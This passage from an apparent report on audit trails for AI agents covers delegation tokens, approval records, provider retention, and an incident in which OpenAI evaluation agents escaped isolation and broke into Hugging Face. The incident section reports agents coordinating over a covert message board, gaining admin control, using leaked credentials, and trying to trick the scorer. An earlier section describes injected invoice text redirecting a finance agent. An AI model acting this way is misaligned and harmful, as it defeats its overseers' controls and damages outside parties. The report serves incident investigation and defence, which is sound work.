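Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, try to supply that link. Their tool labels each exchange with the model and keeps the label in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The label spreads to the processes the exchange starts and to the files and connections those processes use. If an agent writes a script that runs hours later, an investigator should be able to follow the label from the script's actions back to the exchange that produced the script. The team says AgentSight fails in such delayed cases. They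 report an average overhead below 8% and successful case studies, which are encouraging but are little evidence of how the tool would perform on a busy company network. Without such a tool, an operator has to match process records to tool calls by time and machine, which becomes difficult when several agents share one machine.

### Whose account the agent used

Most of these records name an account. How much the name reveals depends on how the operator gives its agents access.

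| Arrangement | Name in the destination's log | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | finance-service | Which agent or program acted, and for whom |
| Borrowed user token | maria.lopez | Whether Maria or an agent acted |
| Separate agent identity | payment-agent | For whom the agent acted |
| Delegated token | maria.lopez, through payment-agent | Whether Maria intended this particular payment |

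When an agent uses a person's token, that person can be blamed for what the agent did. Levine and colleagues note that a log may show that an engineer's token was used to read customer data, but not whether the engineer or an agent made the request. Datadog's researchers found that a project's configuration files could make coding agents run code before the developer had typed anything. If that code used the developer's credentials, logs could attribute its actions to the developer.

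Giving each agent its own identity helps an operator establish which agent acted, but not on whose authority. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a platform for running agents, where every call can be attributed to the agent's service role but the person behind the task is not recorded. They also cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

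Levine and colleagues recommend recording the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving system authenticated. Sometimes no person starts the work. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a sample record in which the delegation chain begins with an automatic incident alert. The operator should then also record who set up the trigger and who is responsible for the agent, so that the chain can be traced back to a person.

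### A token that names both the person and the agent

A token is a digital pass that a program presents to a service, and OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing tokens. *RFC 8693*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives some of a person's rights and the service can't tell it apart from that person. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both the agent and the person.

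To get a delegated token, the agent sends the authorization server, the system that issues tokens, a subject token representing the person and an actor token representing the agent. The server checks both and may then issue a new token for the payment system. Without the expiry time and other technical fields, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "sub": "maria.lopez",
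  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here "aud" is the system that should accept the token, and the top-level "sub" (subject) is Maria, on whose behalf the agent acts. The outer "act" (actor) is the agent now using the token, and the inner "act" is the agent that passed the work to it.

If the agent sends only a subject token, the token it receives can't show that it is acting for Maria. Even if it also sends an actor token, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both Maria and the agent. The payment system must also log the "act" field, which identifies the agent. If it logs only "sub", its entry will look as though Maria made the payment herself.

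The inner name, which identifies an earlier actor, is weaker evidence than the outer one. The standard treats earlier actors as information only and forbids services from using them to decide on access. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that the issuer of the latest token may not have authenticated them. An investigator should check earlier links in the chain against the agents' own hand-off records.

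There is also disagreement about which field should identify the agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (*AI-Auth*; Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), puts the agent in a field called "client_id" and the user in "sub". McGuinness objects that "client_id" identifies a software registration, which several agents may share. If an operator runs twenty invoice agents under one registration, a log that records only "client_id" could not show which of them made a payment. An IETF working group has adopted *AI-Auth*, but neither it nor McGuinness's document is a finished standard. Until the question is settled, an operator should also log an identifier for the individual running agent.

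The draft's minimum audit record includes the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, a time, and an identifier for matching entries. It also includes any risk assessment that influenced the decision and any later withdrawal of access. The list omits the action's arguments and result, so an operator that met only this minimum might know that an agent asked to make a payment for Maria but not how much it paid. The draft also recommends logging a token's identifier or fingerprint rather than the token itself, because a thief could use a full token found in a log.

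Even a perfect token leaves the last question in the table unanswered, because a permission such as "send email" doesn't specify a recipient or a purpose. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a key delegated authority from proof that a person intended a specific result. Existing methods can provide the first but not the second, because the final action depends on how a model interprets the person's request, which is unpredictable. The IETF draft describes a partial remedy, a transaction token that covers a single transaction and stops working if somebody changes details such as the amount.

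### Hand-offs between agents

Authority can grow when one agent passes work to another. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user lets a main agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The main agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that it only has permission to read, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment log contains nothing unusual. The error occurs in the hand-off, so the operator needs a record of the exact request and the permissions passed with it.

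*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) provides a format for such records that includes both agents' identities, the skill requested, the permissions, the time and the outcome, which may be a rejection. The text also calls for a task description, but the sample format has only a task identifier. An operator adopting the format should add the full request, because the finance agent acted on the wording of the request.

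A shared task identifier connects the agents' logs. The component that receives the task creates the identifier, and every agent, gateway and tool copies it into its own entries and passes it on. Each entry also has its own identifier and the identifier of the step that caused it, so an investigator can rebuild the sequence as a tree. Microsoft's agent log works this way.

If one agent drops the identifier, a search for the task won't find that agent's entries, even though they still exist. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows agent B calling an outside service, but not that agent A started the task or that the system chose the third-party skill during the run. An investigator could name the agent that made the call but not the source of the request. The identifier also can't connect separate tasks. In the earlier example of a false account number saved in March and used in June,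 the two tasks would have different identifiers, and only the memory records would link them.

Hand-offs between companies are harder to record. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes that the receiving agent store a fingerprint of the matching entry in the requesting agent's log, together with a signed token that states the scope of the authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among the agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. Surapani and colleagues found no documented implementation of such a cross-company workflow in the literature they reviewed, so these proposals remain unproven in practice.

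### Human approvals

A log entry that reads "approved by user" does not establish whether the approval was real or what it covered. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents often record their own approvals. In its example, a firm's agent summarises a folder and emails documents. The mail gateway logged the delivery, but the authorization server's log holds no grant that covers it. An entry in the agent's own log saying that the user confirmed would not substitute for the missing grant.

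The paper distinguishes a logged confirmation from a grant that applies to the action's specific arguments. Under the IETF draft, a click in the agent's own interface is likewise not sufficient authorization, and the system must link it to a grant from the authorization server. The server could, for example, send a request to the approver's phone through a channel outside the agent. If the grant specifies the account and the amount, the agent can't use approval for one payment to make another.

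The operator must also keep a record of what the approver saw. A manager who pressed "approve" on "Pay Hallam Paper €4,800?" agreed to the supplier and the amount but had no chance to notice a wrong account number. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an approval request show the operation, the destination, the arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of the delegated authority. It should also offer choices besides yes and no, such as approving once or editing the arguments. The record should contain the request exactly as it appeared, the choices, the answer, any edits, and the times of display and reply. If a model wrote the summary on the screen, an investigator needs to compare it with the tool call.

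Products don't always document what they record about approvals. Microsoft's page lists the fields of a tool-call event but not those of an approval event, so an operator should run a test approval and check what the log retains.

Surapani and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests may approve them mechanically, and they consider the right number an open research question. An operator can at least record how many requests each person received and how long each answer took. Sixty approvals in ten minutes would be weak evidence that anyone checked each request. Some people respond to frequent requests by granting a standing approval. The record of each action taken under a standing approval should then refer to that approval and include its limits and expiry date.

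### A sample log entry

The invented entry below adapts a format that Chen and colleagues offer as an illustration rather than a tested design. It records one tool call by the agent that pays invoices. The gateway had blocked an earlier attempt because the receiving account did not match the supplier register.

| Field | Example value | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Event and task | Event 20418, task 7731 | Which other entries belong to the same job |
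| Calling event | Event 20415 | Which hand-off led to this call |
| Earlier attempt | Event 20416, blocked | That this is a second try, and where to find the reason for the block |
| Times (UTC) | Requested 10:03:07, sent 10:09:33, answered 10:09:34 | Whether a "stop" message came before the payment went out |
| Person | maria.lopez | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Agent | payment-agent, instance 3; earlier actor invoice-agent | Which running agent made the call, and which one reportedly asked it to |
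| Credential | Fingerprint of the token | Which grant to look up at the authorization server |
| Tool | create_payment, version 4.1, production | Which code ran, and whether it could move real money |
| Arguments | Supplier 311, account 90417, €4,800, invoice 2207 | Exactly what the agent asked for |
| Rule | Payment limits, version 12 | Which rule was in force |
| Decision and reason | Hold; amount above €1,000 | Why a person became involved |
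| Approval | Request 559, approved by d.okafor at 10:09:31, copy of the screen | Who agreed, and to what |
| Result | Accepted as payment 66120, no error | What the payment system replied |
| Change | Before: no payment for invoice 2207. After: payment 66120, queued | That the money had not yet moved |

The link to the blocked attempt may be the most useful field. Event 20417 occurred between the two attempts. If it shows that the agent changed the supplier's account in the register, the investigator knows why the second attempt passed the check that stopped the first. The copy of the approval screen would show whether d.okafor could have noticed the new account. Because the payment is still in the queue, the operator may have time to cancel it.

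No single component can supply all of these values. The gateway has the rule, the authorization server has the grant, and the payment system has the final status. An operator can assemble the entry from their logs by matching the task and call identifiers. It should also keep the original entries, because otherwise an error in the assembly could be mistaken for an error by the agent.

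## Who holds each record, and can the operator get it?

Different companies often hold the logs behind an entry like that one. Suppose the invoice agent runs in a rented cloud account, uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and pays through a bank. The operator has the transcript, the model provider may have a copy of the prompts, and the bank has a record of whether the money left. Each is a custodian, a party that stores a record and can change, delete or withhold it.

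Record holders also have a stake in the outcome. If the question is whether the model misread an invoice or the operator gave the agent too much access, the model provider and the operator will prefer different answers, and each may hold evidence that the other lacks. Even if both are honest, the operator should secure the records before anyone argues about blame.

| Custodian | What it typically holds | What the operator can usually see | Its interest in the outcome |
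|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Transcript, gateway decisions, approvals, configuration | Whatever it chose to record | May prefer to blame the model or a vendor |
| Model provider | Prompts and outputs for a limited time, safety flags | The response, and at most a summary of the reasoning | May prefer to blame the operator's configuration |
| Agent platform | Session transcripts, hand-offs, tool calls | Whatever the customer's log or export includes | May prefer to blame the model or the user's instructions |
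| Cloud host | Account activity, network and storage logs, sometimes model data | The logs that the operator switched on | May prefer to blame the customer's settings |
| Owner of a tool or destination system | Requests received, changes made, final status | Receipts, statements or an administrator's log | May be liable for accepting a bad request |
| Injured third party | Its own correspondence, system logs and losses | Little, unless it agrees or a court orders it | Wants compensation, and may have made mistakes of its own |

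### The operator's own copies

An operator can save everything that passes through its own harness without asking anyone. Some records are not reliably kept anywhere else. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as it stood in November 2026, its computer-use tool stores screenshots in the customer's environment, and customers control the storage for its memory tool. An operator that deletes those files may destroy the only lasting copy.

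Sometimes the operator's copy is on one employee's laptop. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores session transcripts in plain text on the user's machine. If a developer leaves and the IT department wipes the laptop, that copy is lost, so the operator needs to collect transcripts centrally while the work is going on.

### How long the model provider keeps prompts and answers

Most operators reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the provider. OpenAI stores two kinds of data from these requests, according to its documentation from November 2026. Abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default to enforce its usage policies. Application state is data that a feature needs to work. The Responses API, which OpenAI recommends for reasoning models, keeps each response for at least 30 days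 unless the customer turns storage off. Conversations stay until the customer deletes them.

Application state is more useful to an operator than the abuse-monitoring logs, because the operator's software can refer back to that state in later requests. OpenAI uses the logs for its own enforcement, and an operator shouldn't assume that it can get a copy of them.

Anthropic's default retention period is less clear. In June 2026, Anthropic's help page *How long do you store my organization’s data?* listed a 30-day limit on storing API customers' inputs and outputs, with some exceptions. Under the November documentation, Anthropic does not retain this content by default, except for "Covered Models", which include Claude Fable 5.2 and require 30 days of retention. An operator should get written confirmation of the retention setting on its own account.

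Under either version, the provider's routine copy rarely lasts more than a month. If a supplier complains after six weeks that its money never arrived, the operator will normally have to rely on its own copy of the prompts.

Some companies agree to zero data retention to protect confidential data, which means the provider does not store prompts or responses after replying. OpenAI has to approve the customer first, and then overrides any request to store a response. Anthropic offers this arrangement for Covered Models only with special authorisation. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains how a customer can use such a model by accepting 30-day retention for one part of its account. The same provider can therefore hold different records for two agents in the same company.

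Zero retention also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a session, and it keeps safety classifier results whether or not the session is flagged. OpenAI may retain and review flagged content from particular models after giving the customer written notice. If an agent attacks a computer system, the provider may well hold a long-lived copy of the session. A payment to the wrong supplier will probably not be flagged, and if it is not, only the operator can have kept the prompt.

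Providers may delete an agent's files sooner than its prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic both let an agent run code in a hosted container, a temporary, isolated computer run by the provider. OpenAI deletes the container's data when the container expires, and Anthropic keeps data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days. A script the agent wrote and ran there may be the best evidence of what it did, so the operator should copy such files out at the end of each run.

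### Reasoning that the operator can store but not read

As of November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives customers of its commercial models the raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the readable version is a summary written by a different model. Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning text by default, so an operator that doesn't change the setting will save transcripts with empty reasoning fields, even though it pays for the reasoning. The operator can't easily get around this by telling the model to reason in its answer, because several recent Claude models may refuse.

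OpenAI also supplies a summary of the model's reasoning only on request, and may require the customer's organisation to complete verification first. The summary may omit something the original reasoning mentioned, such as a stranger's email, and the operator has no readable original to check it against.

The operator may, however, hold the original in encrypted form. Anthropic's responses include an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness sends back with later requests so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI's responses do too when the customer has turned storage off. Under zero data retention, this copy may be the only one that survives, and the operator can't read it without the provider's help. An operator should therefore save it and ask in advance whether the provider would decrypt it for an investigation.

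Upgrading to a newer model can also leave the operator with a less complete record of the model's reasoning. According to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning on Bedrock, Amazon's model service, while Claude 4 models return a summary.

An operator that needs the raw text can run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that the company's open models expose their reasoning to whoever runs them. It advises against showing this text to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal confidential instructions. That is also a good reason to limit who can open the stored copy.

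### Which agent products feed the customer's log

An operator that buys a finished agent depends on what the vendor puts in the customer's log. Anthropic's Compliance API lets a customer's security staff retrieve records of how employees use Claude. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced beta coverage of these two agent products for Enterprise customers. Each session record combines prompts, responses and tool activity with the user's verified identity.

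Whether a session appears in the records depends on how the employee reached the agent. The late-2026 version of Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* states that the records include Claude Code sessions that a developer runs locally through the company's Enterprise account. They exclude sessions in which the developer signs in with an API key or reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. They also exclude the prompts and responses of agents that customers build with an API key. The invoice agent would probably be in this group, so the operator would need the agent's harness to keep the transcript.

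Transcripts of the sessions that do appear lack reasoning, images and tool definitions, and in local sessions a marker replaces the standing instructions. An investigator would have to get the tool definitions and standing instructions from the operator's own configuration record.

Anthropic keeps its activity feed, which lists administrative and other events, for six years. But recording starts only when the customer first enables the Compliance API, so an operator that enables it after an incident will find almost no earlier events. Transcripts of local sessions also last six years by default, but the customer can set a shorter period. Lengthening it later does not restore expired transcripts.

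People inside the company can delete evidence too. When an employee deletes a chat, the Compliance API still lists it but no longer returns its content. That employee may have given the instruction that led to the incident. Cloud sessions have no default retention period, and a deleted session disappears even from the list.

Vendors differ a good deal in what they record by default. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure agent for handling cloud faults automatically writes tool inputs and outputs to a log resource in the customer's own account. The fields listed for a model call include the model and the amount of text processed, but not the prompt. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* describes automatic capture of reasoning chains and tool calls for agents on the company's AgentCore Runtime. For Claude models, the captured reasoning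 presumably can't be more complete than the summary Bedrock returns.

### Logs that leave out content by design

Some audit logs omit content on purpose. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* describes one for Agent Mesh, a product for connecting agents. A tool-execution entry records the user, agent, tool, session, duration and any error. The log never includes tool arguments, prompts or model responses. After a mistaken payment, the operator would learn that payment-agent successfully called create_payment for maria.lopez, but not the amount or the receiving account.

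Solace leaves the content out of its logs to protect privacy. If an agent looks up a customer's medical or financial details, a log with full arguments and results becomes a second copy of that data in a system that was not set up to protect it. Often more people can read the log than the original database. AWS similarly argues for removing personal data before a log entry is stored, because every later use of the log would otherwise raise a data protection concern.

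Filtering sensitive data out of logs can remove evidence an investigation needs. A filter that removes bank details to protect suppliers would also remove the wrong account number. As a compromise, the operator could keep an ordinary log without content for daily use and a restricted store with the full inputs, arguments and results, linked by a shared call identifier. The operator could require two people to approve access to the restricted store.

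A log may lack even the fields it supports. Agent Mesh records a refused tool call as a warning but an allowed one at "debug" level, the most detailed setting, which companies often turn off in live systems. An operator that keeps only warnings and errors would lose the record of every permission decision that allowed an action. An administrator can also turn off audit logging for a component without turning off its permission checks, so the agent's behaviour would not reveal the change.

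Common logging standards also treat content as optional. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting data about how software runs. The April 2026 version of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the operation's name, and the model's name where available. It marks the messages to and from the model, the standing instructions and the tool definitions as "Opt-In", so software that follows the standard records them only when someone asks for them. The standard warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and that tool definitions can be large.

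An earlier version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture prompts but required a way to turn capture off, listing privacy as the first reason. According to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the conventions have since moved to a separate project. A product may follow any of these versions, so an operator cannot reliably tell from "Supports OpenTelemetry" in a vendor's brochure whether it will have the prompts.

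An operator can check what each log records by giving the agent a harmless task in a test environment. The task can include a distinctive sentence and a payment of an unusual amount, such as €13.37. The operator then searches each log for both. If the amount appears only in the payment system, the operator knows that its other logs omit tool arguments and can fix this before an incident.

### The cloud host, the tool owner and the injured party

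Who holds the retained data depends on how the operator buys the model. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud company processes the data, and Anthropic confirms that any data retained for Covered Models stays with Amazon or Google. But with "Claude Platform on AWS", Anthropic handles the retained data itself. An operator that asked Anthropic to preserve prompts sent through Bedrock would be contacting the wrong company, and could lose days of a 30-day period before finding out.

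If the cloud host also runs the machines on which the agent works, it can supply network and storage logs that neither the agent nor the model provider wrote. The operator usually has to turn on the more detailed logs beforehand, and pays for their storage.

When an agent uses outside tools, third parties may also hold records. Many agents reach these tools through MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents in a standard format. OpenAI points out that these servers are third-party services with their own retention policies. An operator with a zero-retention agreement may therefore find that a tool company has kept its data for years, or that the company has no records when the operator needs them. Website owners may also log the addresses an agent fetched. These logs could confirm when the agent read a page, but the operator has no automatic right to see them.

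The owner of a destination system often has the best evidence of the final effect but shows customers only part of it. For example, a bank statement can prove that €4,800 left the account, but the operator may need the bank's help to learn whether a fraud check raised a warning or whether the receiving bank could return the money. The bank also has a stake in what its records show, since it might be liable if it ignored a warning.

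Operators can easily overlook injured parties as a source of records. In the invoice case, the supplier has the invoice it sent. If that copy shows a different account number from the one the agent received, somebody changed the invoice on the way. The operator may have no contractual right to see the supplier's email logs, and an unpaid supplier may be unwilling to help. Offering to exchange relevant records before lawyers take over may work better than demanding them. The problem is larger when both sides are technology companies with extensive logs, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and each company held part of the evidence.

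### How the Singapore Consensus divides the work

In the companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define auditability as the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. They divide the work of making agents auditable between the companies that develop them and those that deploy them.

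Agent developers should build the logging system. It should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Developers should also give end users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers (the operators in this report) should configure the logging for their own use, protect the logs, make tampering detectable and set up alerts. Whoever runs the orchestration layer is responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent across multiple agents.

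This division is sensible, but an operator can configure only what the developer has built. For instance, Solace does not support custom code that adds fields to Agent Mesh's audit log, so an operator that wants the tool arguments has to record them somewhere else.

The guidance on auditability also assigns no separate duties to model providers, cloud hosts or tool owners, although they hold some of the evidence that an operator is least able to collect itself. Bengio and colleagues do ask model developers to signal material changes to a model, but under a different principle, on agent identity. The consensus is not binding, so an operator that wants these companies to keep and hand over records needs a contract.

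### What to ask for in the contract

The time limits below are suggestions rather than an industry standard.

| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Export | A continuous copy of all records about the operator's agents, in a documented format, to storage that the operator controls |
| Preservation on notice | Within 24 hours of a written request, a halt to the deletion of named records, including those held by subcontractors |
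| Retention | A minimum period for each type of record, and a list of who can shorten it or delete early |
| Notice of logging changes | 30 days' warning before a change to a field, a default or a retention period, and immediate notice of a logging failure |
| Cooperation | A named contact, deadlines for answers, access to flagged content and decrypted reasoning, and a signed statement of how the company produced its records |

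The right to export records is the most valuable contract term, because an operator can use it before anyone knows that an incident has occurred. Anthropic advises customers to archive content under legal hold, since its Compliance API cannot return deleted content. The API supplies no total count or checksum for checking whether an export is complete. Anthropic recommends logging where each export began and ended and how many records it contained, and storing each record with its source, the query, the time and a digital fingerprint. An operator could ask other vendors for a total count, which would make missing records easier to notice.

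A preservation request must arrive before the records are deleted. If the operator discovers a mistaken payment on day 25 of a 30-day retention period, it has five days to find out who holds the records and send the request. It should prepare the request in advance, with the account numbers and the right address for each company. Under zero retention, a request may save safety flags and other technical data, but it can't recover ordinary prompts. Retention periods in the contract should match the operator's legal duties, which differ by industry and country.

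Notice of changes matters because an agent may keep working normally when its logging fails. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a user reported that one type of reasoning summary had started coming back empty. Someone who replied reproduced the fault on three models and passed it on to OpenAI. An agent could have kept paying invoices while its operator saved blank summaries. Besides asking for notice, an operator can set an alert for a field that suddenly becomes empty.

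Cooperation is likely to be the hardest term to obtain, particularly access to decrypted reasoning, which both companies withhold partly to prevent misuse of their models. A provider might accept a narrower term under which its own staff read the reasoning and answer specific questions, such as whether the new bank details appear in it. The provider would have an interest in the result, but the investigator could still check its answers against the saved context.

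A small company will rarely persuade a large provider to change its standard terms. It can still compare vendors' export functions before it buys, and deny an agent access to payments if the vendor's log omits the amounts.

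## What did the records show in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a laboratory test with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers get. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest.

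An operator therefore can't use the case to estimate how often its own agent would attack another company. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the harness and standing instructions of its Codex coding product could cut the rate of such break-ins to less than 1% of the baseline. OpenAI also had records that its customers don't get, above all the models' raw reasoning. The problems with the evidence are more general: several companies held the logs, staff saw early warnings without recognising what they meant, the transcripts lacked timestamps, and there was far more text than people could read.

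The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents began leaving notes for one another in the store, and they also found a way through it to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used credentials exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into the company's production systems.

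The published accounts draw on five sets of records:

| Record | Who held it | What it could establish | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs from the code sandbox that the agents attacked from | A third party, until Hugging Face retrieved some of them | The commands the agents sent | Which model sent them, and who was running it |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | Where the commands took effect | How the agents had prepared |
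| Security alerts | OpenAI | Unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems | Whether the agents had reached another company |
| Message board | OpenAI | What the agents told one another | Which run was behind each self-chosen name |
| Transcripts | OpenAI | The reasoning and tool calls in each run | When each action happened |

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the last attack. By then the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had concluded that autonomous agents were responsible, but it did not know which model they used. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later, fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

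Most of this detail came from a code sandbox, an isolated computer for running programs, that belonged to neither company. A customer of the cloud company Modal had set it up, and the agents had taken it over and used it as their base for the attack. While Hugging Face's staff were working to stop the intrusion, they retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. They then matched the commands in those logs with entries in Hugging Face's own platform logs to see both what the agents sent and what happened when it arrived.

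Hugging Face was partly lucky to have records from both sides of the exchange. If somebody had shut the sandbox down a day earlier, it might have had only its own. The figure of 17,600 counts only the actions Hugging Face recovered, so the total can't be determined from it. The agents had encrypted many of the commands and files they sent, and Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of them.

The start time of the attack depends on what counts as an action. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI dates the first code that agents ran in the sandbox to 08:30 that morning. The two times may be compatible, because Hugging Face also counted submissions to a testing service that the sandbox hosted. An investigator who merged the timelines without checking these definitions could easily report a six-hour gap that did not exist.

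Hugging Face used its own AI agents to read the log, and they did in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. The outside investigators who later worked at OpenAI ran into the same kind of filter, and OpenAI had to turn it off for them. An operator that plans to analyse its logs with a hosted model should check beforehand whether safety filters will block such material.

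### The alerts inside OpenAI

OpenAI had relevant records weeks before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a scan of the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

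The June alert led to a largely correct account of what the agents were doing, so missing data can't explain why staff let the test continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons. If an operator records such a decision like any other approval, including who made it, what they had seen and why they thought it was safe to continue, a later investigator can tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one.

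The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it fail on 4 July. Responders then found signs that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and replaced it with a fresh installation, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had built a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the communication between agents. Jackson and Ford (2026) argue in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company missed multiple chances to spot the activity. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

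### How the two companies made the connection

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own systems then held the transcripts of the agents that had carried out the attack. Searching them for "Hugging Face" might have revealed the connection that day.

Responders found the link to Hugging Face through a separate alert on 19 July about unusual activity under accounts belonging to Artifactory, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, they found that the agents had been using an outside storage account, which contained Hugging Face credentials. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, and it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own break-in. Its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's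 Artifactory server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out the irony that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking another company to revoke some passwords.

A matching credential is strong evidence because such codes are long and random, so two companies are very unlikely to hold the same one by chance. The hostname, unlike the credential, pointed to a particular company. Hugging Face had the hostname in its records but apparently had not identified the owner.

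Nobody had designed these links. An agent that breaks into another company's systems doesn't carry the shared task identifier that cooperating agents can pass between companies. As the best substitute, an operator can keep searchable records of the addresses its agents contacted and fingerprints of the credentials they used. It can then check within minutes whether the list of suspicious addresses from the company that was broken into includes any of the operator's own.

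### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI invited three researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

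The team worked from two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and after reassembling them the team counted more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to request any further data.

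Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and an AI search of the transcripts indicated that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The team needed both sources to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so follow instructions from one agent to the next. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent, so their original task would not have explained what they did next.

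The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were more interested in how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. The team used AI to analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and getting solutions or other agents' work as the main motive for about 30. These proportions are rough because the two motives overlap and the team had no time to check the labels carefully. Hugging Face could not have distinguished the motives from its own logs, because a command that downloads a private dataset looks the same with either motive.

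Neither source shows why many of the agents stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven of the most important coordinators had stopped. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which one. A simple log of when each run started and stopped, and why, would probably have settled the question. Without it, nobody can say whether a safeguard, a budget limit or a fault had slowed the attack, which was already fading when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

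### Were the transcripts complete?

The first transcripts OpenAI supplied were a poor sample. OpenAI had picked about 285 by searching for known signs of the intrusion, such as the names of the systems involved. That kind of search finds the agents that investigators already suspect. On their second visit, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board, and 15 of them concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The team could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

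For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule: it supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the two models, between 7 and 13 July, that mentioned the board's location in Artifactory. This produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

The team then repeated its completeness test. It sampled 100 messages from the same week, excluding files, and had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages. For six others, it found an agent in the set that had probably written the message, but not the action. It found no author for the last one.

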